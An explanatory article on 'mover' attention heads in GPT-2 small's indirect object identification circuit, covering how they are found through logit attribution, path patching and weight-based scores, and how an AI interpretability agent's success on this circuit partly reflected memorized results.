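# Mover heads: attention heads that copy an earlier token to a language model's output

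## How an attention head copies a token to the output

A mover head is an attention head that copies an earlier word into a language model's prediction of the next word. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, strongly prefers "Mary" to "John". Three of its 144 attention heads make the largest direct contributions to that preference. At the end of the prompt, they attend to "Mary" and raise its chance of coming next. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found these heads and named them name mover heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The shorter term "mover head" also covers heads that copy other kinds of words. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, use it for heads that copy color words as well as names, and describe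 such heads as writing "in the direction of the token that they attend to".

A mover head is an attention head that attends from the final position of a prompt to an earlier token and raises that token's logit. A head is not a mover head if it attends to "Mary" but writes something that has no bearing on the next word, or if it raises the logit of "Mary" using information from another position.

### From tokens to logits

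GPT-2 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. It takes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. A token that starts a word usually includes the space before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that "Ralph" can be a single token when it follows a space, but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Because heads copy tokens rather than words, an experimenter has to check how a name splits before using it.

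For each token, the model looks up a vector called the embedding, which is several hundred numbers long in a small model. Every layer then adds to that vector. An attention layer adds information from this and earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time) adds something it computes from the current vector. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. No component can overwrite it, so a later component can cancel what an earlier one added only by adding the opposite.

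After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. Most work on mover heads therefore reports the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. A logit difference of *d* means the odds of the right answer over the wrong one are *e* to the power *d*.

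The residual stream is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a vector is the same as multiplying each part and adding up. So the logit of a token *w* splits into one term per component:

$$\text{logit}(w) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m\Big)\cdot u_w$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding at the last position, each $h$ and $m$ is what one head or one MLP added there, $u_w$ is the unembedding vector of the token, and $\sigma$ comes from the final normalization. GPT-2's normalization subtracts the mean of the vector, divides by its spread and applies a learned scale and offset. Everything except the division can be folded into $u_w$, plus a constant for each token. But the spread depends on the whole stream, so changing one head's output changes the scale that applies to all the others. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) follow the usual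 practice of keeping $\sigma$ at its value from the actual run, which makes the split exact for that run. The same treatment works for RMSNorm, a variant used in newer models such as Llama 2 that doesn't subtract the mean.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that carry information from one position to another. At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of each query with the keys at the same position and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by a fourth learned matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position.

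Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this for the last position *n* as

$$h_n = \sum_{j \le n} a_{n,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream that the head receives at position *j* and $a_{n,j}$ is the attention from *n* to *j*. The matrix $W_{OV}$ combines the value and output matrices. It makes up the head's OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. The query and key matrices combine in the same way into the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends.

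Researchers can study a head's QK and OV circuits separately. Elhage and colleagues show why with a thought experiment for models that have only attention layers: run the model once and store every attention weight, then run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because the only nonlinear step was computing the attention weights. For a mover head, researchers can therefore test whether the OV circuit copies, meaning that it turns the vector of "Mary" into one that aligns with the unembedding vector of "Mary", and separately explain why the QK circuit makes the head attend to "Mary" and not "John".

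Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a model with a single attention layer copied to a significant degree by their summary measure. Unlike these heads, a mover head in a deeper model has a query that can depend on what earlier layers have computed about the prompt, which lets it copy one particular token out of several candidates.

The model computes the next-token logits only from the residual stream at the last position, so, as McGrath and colleagues note, only components at that position can change the logits directly. A component that writes at the position of "Mary" can affect the output only if a later attention head moves what it wrote to the last position. A head whose query is at the last position can copy "Mary" from ten tokens back and add it directly to the vector that the unembedding matrix multiplies.

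Putting the two formulas together gives the contribution of one head, by way of one earlier token, to one logit:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\, a_{n,j}\, x_j W_{OV}\cdot u_w$$

This calculation is called direct logit attribution, and researchers still use it routinely. For example, the 2026 paper *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* sums these terms, without the normalization, over two parts of a prompt to compare what each part contributes to the next token.

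For example, suppose a head at the end of the Mary and John prompt puts 0.6 of its attention on "Mary" and a total of 0.1 on the two occurrences of "John". The rest goes to words with a negligible effect on either name's logit. Suppose also that the head's OV circuit adds 5 to a name's logit for each unit of attention on that name.

| Token | Attention | Logits per unit of attention | Added to the token's logit |
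|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 |
| John | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The head contributes 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 to the logit difference, which by itself would change even odds to about 12 to 1 in favor of "Mary". If the OV circuit stays the same but the attention is split evenly, with 0.35 on each name, the head adds 1.75 to both logits. It still copies names and makes them more likely relative to other words, but it contributes nothing to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

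Researchers use the logit difference because it doesn't change when something raises both names' logits equally. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than other scores, partly because the same change in a logit can change a probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to a logit, for example, can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They also warn that the difference rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, so damaging a model that was confidently wrong can look like an improvement. Looking at the two logits separately guards against this.

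### The indirect object task

The Mary and John prompt is an example of a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object (IO). John is the subject, and S1 and S2 are the two places where his name occurs. END is the final position, here the word "to".

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from short lists of common words. Every filler is one token long, so positions line up across prompts from the same template. Each template has a version that names the indirect object first and one that names it second, so a head that always attended to the first name would be right only half the time.

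GPT-2 small does the task well. Over 100,000 prompts, it gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the mean difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. The mean probability of the indirect object was only 49%, since many words other than a name can follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on its own prompts. Part of the gap between 99.3% and 79.7% may come from scoring, because it is easier for the indirect object to outscore the subject than to outscore every other token in the vocabulary.

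The experiments also need prompts on which the task has no answer. Wang and colleagues made these by keeping the templates and putting in three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The prompt is still grammatical and a person should still come next, but no name repeats, so nothing identifies Alice or Bob as the answer.

### Removing and replacing parts of the model

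Direct logit attribution needs only one run of the model. To find out what depends on a component, researchers change its output and observe the effect. Ablation means disabling a component, which can be done in several ways that remove different things.

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the component's usual output as a constant background. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, which keeps what the prompts have in common and removes what varies between them. Averaged over the three-name prompts, a name mover head's output would still indicate that a name comes next, but not which name. Wang and colleagues averaged separately for each template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. They didn't average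 over the IOI prompts themselves because those all contain a repeated name, and the average would have kept that information. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on one other prompt. This keeps the output realistic, but the result from a single prompt can be misleading, and McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each measurement.

Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, in which an experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves some internal values, and writes them into a run on another prompt. Writing values from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary, while writing clean values into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show why the two tests can identify different heads. If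 either of two heads can do a job alone, noising one at a time changes nothing and so misses both, while denoising identifies each. If the job needs both heads, noising identifies each, but denoising one at a time misses both.

A patching result also depends on how the two prompts differ. Replacing Mary and John with Alice and Bob throughout keeps the pattern of repetition, so patching finds components that carry the identity of the names. Changing only the second "John" to "Mary" makes John the answer, so patching finds components that track which name is the indirect object and where it appears. Patching can't detect components that behave the same on both prompts, even if the model relies on them heavily.

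Researchers also have to decide whether other components can recompute after the replacement. McGrath and colleagues define the total effect of a change as its effect on the output when every later component can recompute, and the direct effect as its effect when all other components keep their original values. If the invented head above, which contributes 2.5, is zeroed while everything else stays fixed, the logit difference falls by 2.5, so the direct effect of zeroing it is −2.5. If later heads then recompute and the logit difference falls by only 1.0, the total effect is −1.0, and the later heads have offset 1.5 of the drop. Early heads tend to have almost no direct effect but a large total effect through the heads that depend on them.

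Path patching separates these routes. Wang and colleagues introduced it to measure how much one head, the sender, affects a chosen receiver, which can be the query, key or value input of later heads or the final residual stream. It takes four forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the model over a prompt:

1. Run the three-name prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original IOI prompt and save the output of every head.
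3. Run the IOI prompt again with the sender's output from pass 1 and all other heads frozen at their outputs from pass 2. Let the MLPs and normalizations recompute, and record what would arrive at the receiver.
4. Run the IOI prompt a last time, insert the recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in pass 3 blocks every path from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the procedure measures what they call the head's direct effect on the logits. They use "direct effect" slightly more loosely than McGrath and colleagues do, because the MLP outputs can change in pass 3. A head's direct effect measured by path patching can therefore differ from its direct logit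 attribution, so anyone comparing figures from two papers should check which measure each paper reports.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) later extended the method from single senders to any set of paths. A researcher declares which paths matter, feeds all the others a different prompt, and measures how much the output changes. The paper treats the choice of prompts as part of the claim, since an explanation that holds on one set of prompts may fail on another.

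### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits, looking at each step for the heads that fed the ones they had already found. This gave them a circuit, a subset of the model's components that accounts for most of a behavior. A person could solve the task by finding all the names in the sentence, dropping any name that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left. The circuit does something close to this with 26 heads in seven classes. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Heads are numbered by layer and then by position in the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

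| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the subject's name to the token just after S1 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from S2 back to S1 and record where the repeated name first stood |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from S2 to the token after S1 and supply the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend from END to S2 and turn the name mover heads' queries away from the subject |
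| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from END to the names, mainly the indirect object, and raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names from END and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally, and more when the name mover heads are gone |

The early heads pass along information about John, the name to avoid. Mary's name reaches the end of the prompt only in the last step, when the name mover heads copy it there.

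The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, but most of them matter at only one or two positions, so the circuit includes just 1.1% of all head-position pairs. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the other heads, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

That figure doesn't show that the list of heads is right, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the full model about as well. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model to test whether the two still behaved alike. They found that the two did when the heads were chosen at random or removed a whole class at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 logits apart, nearly the size of the whole effect. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had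 no obvious interpretation.

The analysis also covers only attention heads. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together took the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favored John. Wang and colleagues did not determine what those MLPs contribute.

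## Finding the heads that write the answer and checking that they copy

Wang and colleagues found the name mover heads in three steps. They ranked every head by its direct effect on the logit difference, looked at where the top heads attended, and tested whether those heads' OV circuits copy names. A head that isn't a mover head can pass one step and fail another, so a claim to have found a mover head needs all three.

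### Ranking heads by direct effect

The cheap way to rank heads is direct logit attribution. For the logit difference, a head's score is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\, h\cdot (u_{IO} - u_{S})$$

One run of the prompt gives this number for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Path patching takes more compute because, although its first two passes serve every head, the third has to be repeated for each one. A full ranking therefore takes about 146 passes per pair of prompts. That is manageable for GPT-2 small, but in a model with thousands of heads it makes sense to run attribution first and path-patch only the heads near the top.

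The two methods can also disagree. Attribution counts everything a head writes, including what it would write on any prompt. Suppose a head always adds 0.8 more to "Mary" than to "John" because "Mary" is more common after "to". Attribution gives the head a score of 0.8, but path patching gives it 0 because the head's output on the comparison prompt contains the same 0.8. Averaging over many random pairs of names mostly cancels such biases, but on a single prompt they can make an irrelevant head rank higher. Path patching also includes how the MLPs and the normalization respond to the change in the head's output, which attribution ignores.

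A path patching score depends on the comparison prompt. Take the invented head from the previous section, which adds 3.0 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.5 to that of "John", and ignore the MLPs and the normalization:

| Prompt that supplies the replacement output | Head's contribution after patching | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Same names and roles, but a different place | 2.5 | 0 |
| Three unrelated names | 0 | 2.5 |
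| Same names, but Mary gives the drink | −2.5 | 5.0 |

With three unrelated names, the head writes "Alice" or "Bob", which affects neither "Mary" nor "John", so the fall equals the head's attribution. If Mary gives the drink, the head copies "John" instead, and the fall is twice as large even though the head is the same. Wang and colleagues used the three-name prompts. These prompts still lead the model to predict a name, so a head that only makes names in general more likely scores zero.

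In GPT-2 small, only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect on the logit difference. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered it, so these heads push the output toward the indirect object, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these push the output away from the indirect object.

Ranking heads by logit difference misses those that copy both names equally. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer model with only two heads, where one head's output lined up best with the sum of the two names' vectors and the other's with their difference. A ranking by logit difference would mostly miss the first head, even though it contributes much of what makes either name likely. GPT-2 small has similar heads. According to Wang and colleagues, 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to the indirect object and to S1 and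 copy both. Ranking heads by the sum of the two logits as well as by the difference would catch such heads without extra runs.

A large score doesn't show what a head does, either. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a recovery of −0.54 for head 10.7 on this task, meaning that patching the head moved the output away from the right answer, and calls this the signature of a backup name mover. Wang and colleagues classed the same head as a negative name mover, because it attends to names and pushes the output away from them. The negative score fits their label better, since a backup head should matter little while the main heads are intact. But the score alone isn't enough to tell the two roles apart, which requires checking what the head attends to and what it writes.

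### Comparing attention with output

The second step is to check where the top heads attend. Wang and colleagues found that, at END, the three heads with large positive effects put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object.

Attention figures from different papers may not be comparable, because many heads put a lot of attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) drop the beginning-of-text token and rescale the other weights so they add up to 1. On three prompts, their tool measured head 9.9's attention to the right name as 0.81, 0.87 and 0.87. The rescaling probably accounts for part of the gap between these values and 0.59. If a head puts 0.3 on the first token and 0.6 on "Mary", rescaling turns the 0.6 into 0.86.

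A head can attend strongly to "Mary" without writing "Mary". To test whether attention predicts output, Wang and colleagues plotted each head's attention to a name against the dot product of its output with that name's unembedding vector. They did this for the indirect object and the subject, adding up the attention on S1 and S2 for the subject. If the head copies, more attention to a name should mean more output in that name's direction. The correlation was above 0.81 over 500 samples. The dot products leave out the final normalization, so they aren't in logits, but Wang and colleagues got similar plots when they tried to approximate it.

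This is good evidence, but a head could pass the test without copying from the name. Earlier layers may have stored information about Mary at other positions, such as the comma after the first clause. A head that attends to both "Mary" and the comma could get most of its "Mary" output from the comma, and its attention to the name would still rise and fall with its output. Splitting the output by source position, using the previous section's formula for one head and one earlier token, rules this out. For a mover head, nearly all of the output along "Mary" should come from the position of "Mary".

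### Testing the OV circuit on its own

The third step checks whether a head copies without using its attention pattern. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at the position of a name just after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and converted the result to logits with the final normalization and the unembedding matrix. This simulates the head attending only to that token. The copy score is the share of names whose logits rank in the top five. Across 1,000 samples, all three name mover heads scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

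The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a name would be in the top five by chance about once in 10,000 tries. An average approaching 20% would be far above that, which suggests that some heads other than these three also copy names.

The score also leaves several things out:

- It has no scale. Doubling or halving everything in the OV matrix leaves the ranking of the logits the same, so a head with a tiny output can score 100% and contribute almost nothing.
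- Its input is a stand-in. A head in layer 9 receives the residual stream after eight more layers have added to it, and those layers may have changed how the model represents the name.
- It covers only the tokens that go in. A high score on names doesn't show that the head copies colors or letters.
- It can't show whether the head ever attends to a name.

The copy score comes last in the procedure because of the first problem. By that point, the ranking has already shown that the head's output is large enough to matter. The table below shows the results that the three steps would give for different heads.

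| Head | Effect on logit difference | Attention from END | Copy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover head | Large, positive | Mostly on the indirect object | High |
| Attends to the answer but writes something unrelated to it | Near zero | Mostly on the indirect object | Low |
| Copies both names equally | Near zero | Split between the two names | High |
| Can copy names but looks elsewhere on this prompt | Near zero | Little on either name | High |
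| Writes the answer using information from another position | Large, positive | Little on the indirect object | High or low |

The last row matters in practice. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but some of these didn't attend to the two names. An experimenter who stopped after the ranking would have mislabeled those heads as name movers.

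### Reading a head's function from its weights

The copy score needs only the weights and a list of names, so nothing limits it to heads that a ranking has picked out. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned the idea into a general method called MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS). For each head they compute

$$M = E\, W_{OV}\, U$$

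where *E* is the embedding matrix and *U* the unembedding matrix. *M* has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row *s* and column *t* measures how strongly the head promotes *t* when it attends to *s*. A head that copies names has its largest entries on the diagonal, at least in the rows for names. For most models Elhelo and Geva first passed the embeddings through the first MLP, much as Wang and colleagues did.

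A relation *R*, such as country to capital, is then a list of token pairs, and the head's score for it is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the *k* largest entries in the first token's row:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[t \in \text{top-}k(m_s)\big]$$

Here $D_R$ is the list of pairs and $m_s$ is the row for token *s*. For copying in GPT-2 models, *k* is 1, which is stricter than the top five used in the copy score, and for most other relations *k* is 10. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15%. To see whether random weights could pass, they applied the method to random matrices with the same mean and spread as the trained ones. No random matrix passed in five of the six models tested. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the trained heads.

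Weights alone don't show what a head does when the model runs, so Elhelo and Geva compared the scores with actual outputs on prompts such as "This is a document about" followed by the source word. For name copying in GPT-2 xl, the correlation across heads was 0.97 when they forced each head to attend only to the name, and 0.70 when the heads attended freely. The drop is expected because the method leaves out the QK circuit. The method also ignores the heads' bias terms.

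They also removed the heads that scored highest for a relation and tested the model on a task that needs it. For name copying, the prompt was "John-> John; Donna-> Donna;" followed by another name and an arrow. In Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 70B, zeroing the top 205 of 5,120 heads at the last position cut accuracy from 99% to 5%, while removing 205 random heads had no effect. Removing the top 205 also lowered average accuracy on three tasks that need other relations, from 97% to 83%, so these heads matter mostly for copying names but also contribute to other tasks.

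In GPT-2 small, MAPS recovered all three name mover heads, and a version of the score that reverses the sign of *M* recovered the two negative ones. MAPS also found 21 other heads that copy names, including six of the eight backup heads, for a total of 24 name-copying heads out of 144. In GPT-2 medium, it recovered the mover heads that Merullo and colleagues had described, plus 31 others. Elhelo and Geva left five labeled heads out of that comparison because they found no explanation in the paper for why those heads were movers.

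If 24 heads can copy names but only three do most of the copying on the indirect object task, the others must either attend elsewhere or write too little. Head 8.11 attends elsewhere. Its weights give it a name-copying score of 0.88, but it promoted the name in only 23% of cases on "This is a document about" followed by a name, compared with 92% on the "John-> John" prompt. Its OV circuit was the same in both cases, but the context changed how much attention the name got. Weight-based scores therefore only identify candidates. They show what a head would write if it attended to a name, but the experimenter has to run the model to find out when it does.

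Elhelo and Geva also found that each name mover and negative name mover in GPT-2 small implements many other relations. In GPT-2 medium, many of the mover heads also map a year to the next year, or a country to its capital or language. "Name mover" therefore describes only one use of a head, the one an experimenter was studying.

The strength of this evidence depends on the threshold. The list of countries and capitals for GPT-2 has 43 pairs, and a head passes if the right capital is among its ten strongest outputs for at least seven countries. Seven is far more than chance would produce, but it is weaker evidence that a head specializes in capitals than a copy score above 95% is that a head specializes in names. The scores also suggest that copying names is more specialized than the word "copying" implies. The best head in Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.83 on names, while the best on a random sample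 of common words scored 0.22. In GPT-2 xl the figures were 0.92 and 0.52. Showing that a head moves colors or answer letters therefore requires testing it on colors or letters.

### Splitting a head into smaller parts

If one head does several things, its weights might split into parts that each do one thing. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to split the heads of the indirect object circuit this way.

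Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, use singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. In GPT-2 small, a head's QK matrix has 64 such pieces, and its OV matrix has 65 when the biases are included. Ahmad and colleagues learned a weight between 0 and 1 for every piece in every head and MLP. They trained the weights to keep the model's predictions the same, with a penalty on large weights.

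Removing about 91% of the pieces on the indirect object task left a model with 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model. Its predictions matched the full model's 77% of the time. The remaining pieces were concentrated in heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified, including the name movers. This gives some independent support to the circuit, since the training had no access to the labels. But the predictions differed on the other 23% of prompts, so the removed pieces also affect the model's output.

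Ahmad and colleagues then looked closely at head 9.6 and interpreted three of its directions:

| Direction | What it responds to | Example values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first token of the text | 20 to 25 times larger there than at later tokens |
| 7 | Names as opposed to actions | +3.52 on average for names, −4.44 for words such as "went" and "gave" |
| 28 | Names, often more strongly at first mention | 5.22 for the first "Kevin", 2.07 for the second |

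The first direction also appears in other heads and may be related to the attention that many heads put on the first token. The other two would help a head find names, but neither can pick the right one. Direction 28 responds less to a second mention, which could help the head avoid S2, but the indirect object and S1 are both first mentions, so the head needs other information to tell Mary from the first John. Ahmad and colleagues also say that they haven't established what each direction causes. These descriptions are based on which words activate a direction, not on testing whether the head fails when it is removed.

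*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives a reason to think that such directions are meaningful. In a toy model, only a few singular directions accounted for a head's attention when the features the head was meant to detect were present in the input. When those features were absent, the attention was spread over many directions. The paper then examined heads in Pythia, a family of openly released models, including four name movers attending from END to the indirect object. The heads' attention generally came to depend on fewer directions during training, as one would expect if the model learns to use specific features. However, the Pythia analysis uses a single prompt, about Simon giving Andrew a basketball. One of the four name movers is head 10.7, which is unrelated to the head 10.7 in GPT-2 small that works against the answer, because head numbers don't correspond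 between models.

Perpendicular directions are mathematically convenient, but a model need not organize its functions along them. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) drop the requirement that directions be perpendicular in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They learn many components for each weight matrix, each of which switches on only when a particular feature is present in the model's activations. For GPT-2 small, they trained 6,144 components for each of 72 matrices, or 442,368 in all.

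Without using any circuit labels in training, they recovered components that match several of Wang and colleagues' classes. They also found that components in the output of S-inhibition head 8.6 feed the query side of the name movers. Deleting one pair of components from the weights of 8.6 largely removed the head's attention to its usual target, which is stronger evidence than a list of words that activate a component. The components are still coarser than the task. In induction head 5.5, for example, they found a component for "token following a name" but none for "token after John".

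*From Correlation to Cause* looks at the activations instead. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of features, only some of which are active at a time, on the residual stream at END in layer 9. Each of the 16 names in its prompts had at least one feature that was strongly active when the name was the indirect object (30 to 52 on average) and barely active when it was the subject (0 to 7). The paper warns that this evidence is only correlational, so it doesn't establish that a feature represents, for example, "Mary is the indirect object." A feature at END also shows only that the name's identity has reached that position, not which head brought it there. If the activations come from after heads 9.6 and 9.9 have written, the feature may just be those heads' output.

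The three steps are still needed, but this work suggests why a name mover passes the copy test for so many names. With a rank of about 64, the head can't have a separate, perpendicular direction for each of 100 names, so it has to copy them through shared directions.

### Why this circuit is a weak test of an automated tool

Most of the procedure is routine enough to hand to an AI agent. Haklay and colleagues built one on Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025. They gave it 20 prompts for a task and a list of the heads in a published circuit, and asked it to work out what each head does. It could inspect attention patterns, project internal vectors onto the vocabulary, and patch activations between prompts it designed. GPT-5 then judged which published description each of the agent's explanations matched. The agent did fairly well across six published circuits, including the one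 in GPT-2 small, but so did a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one go.

The problem is that Claude could already give the answer from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect object circuit, without experiments or web access, it named 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 as the name mover heads and correctly listed all four S-inhibition heads. But its notes got the task backwards, saying that the model should predict the repeated name, so it seems to have recalled the list of heads without understanding the circuit. GPT-5 did worse. It named 9.6 and 9.9 but left out 10.0, got one of its two S-inhibition heads wrong, and wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

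Such recall is easy to miss. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations used different words from the paper's. The recall showed in one of the simpler system's explanations, which used the paper's term when it described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much the systems relied on memory by mixing the experimental results with scrambled versions of themselves. If Claude were only reciting from memory, the scrambling shouldn't affect its accuracy. Accuracy stayed steady until scrambled values made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so the systems did use the evidence, and memory can't explain all of their success. It is less clear why accuracy stayed steady before that point. Claude may have still been able to use the real results despite the noise, or it may have filled the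 gaps from memory.

Either way, recovering this circuit is weak evidence that a tool could analyze an unfamiliar one. A tool that had only memorized the published answer would also get it right, and many later papers and tutorials repeat the same head numbers. Testing on another published circuit may not help much. Claude didn't recognize a task about tracking which object is in which box, but it still guessed an algorithm broadly like the published one from a single example prompt. A more convincing test would use an unpublished circuit or a model with a mechanism that the experimenter built in.

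The agent's report on 9.9 also shows what the agent can miss when it studies one head at a time. It concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action, attends to that person's name and promotes it. It was right about the attention and promotion, but it also credited 9.9 with choosing the recipient. Wang and colleagues had traced most of that choice to the S-inhibition heads that feed 9.9's query. None of the agent's tools tested the OV circuit separately from attention, so it had no easy way to distinguish copying a name from choosing which name to copy.

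Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need a published answer to compare against. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads in a circuit, they swapped the QK circuits and the OV circuits separately on 40 prompts, measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, and averaged the two results to get a distance between the heads. By this measure, 9.6 and 9.9 were closer to 10.0 than heads from the other classes. This supports grouping the three together, and it doesn't depend on anyone's description of what the heads do.

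The classes as a whole did less well. A silhouette score compares each head's distance to its own class with its distance to the nearest other class, and runs from −1 to 1. Wang and colleagues' classes scored 0.21, against −0.28 for random groups of heads. The grouping is clearly better than chance, but many heads within a class still differ a lot from one another.

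## Tracing how a mover head's query selects its target

A name mover head copies whatever it attends to, so it can only copy "Mary" instead of "John" by attending to "Mary". That attention depends on the head's query at END and its key at the name. Information in GPT-2 only moves forward, so the keys and values at "Mary" and the first "John" are the same whichever name is repeated later. If replacing the second "John" with "Mary" shifts a head's attention from "Mary" to the first "John", the shift must come from the head's query.

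### The heads that change the query

Wang and colleagues therefore used path patching with the name movers' queries as the receiver. For one head at a time, they replaced its contribution to the queries of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 with its output on a three-name prompt. Patching 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 or 8.10 clearly lowered the logit difference. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to the indirect object. They called these four S-inhibition heads because they normally reduce attention to the subject. In other tasks, a mover head's query can depend on different heads, such as content gatherer heads, which bring information about the wanted option to the final position.

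From END, the S-inhibition heads attend mostly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51, so anything they write about S1 must have reached S2 first. Wang and colleagues used path patching into these heads' values to trace the information back to the duplicate token heads, which attend to S1, and the induction heads, which attend to the token after it. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 act on the S-inhibition heads' keys, so they probably affect how strongly those heads attend to S2. Wang and colleagues list the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns among the things they don't understand.

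### Separating the name to avoid from the place to avoid

An S-inhibition head could steer the name movers with a token signal ("avoid John") or a position signal ("avoid the place where the repeated name first appeared"). On an ordinary prompt, both signals lead to the same answer. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original prompt but replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on a different prompt. The model then computed everything after those heads using the replaced outputs.

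The table shows the six conditions for an original prompt with the names Mary, John, John. The score is always the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues summarized the results with a simple formula:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

$S_{pos}$ is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is inverted. $S_{tok}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 if the signal is to avoid "Mary".

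| Names in the prompt that supplies the output | $S_{tok}$ | $S_{pos}$ | Measured | Predicted | Predicted minus measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John (no change) | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 | −0.25 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | 0 | 1 | 2.45 | 2.31 | −0.14 |
| John, Mary, Mary | −1 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.32 | −0.45 |
| John, Mary, John | 1 | −1 | −0.99 | −1.32 | −0.33 |
| Bob, Alice, Bob | 0 | −1 | −1.96 | −2.31 | −0.35 |
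| Mary, John, Mary | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 | −0.14 |

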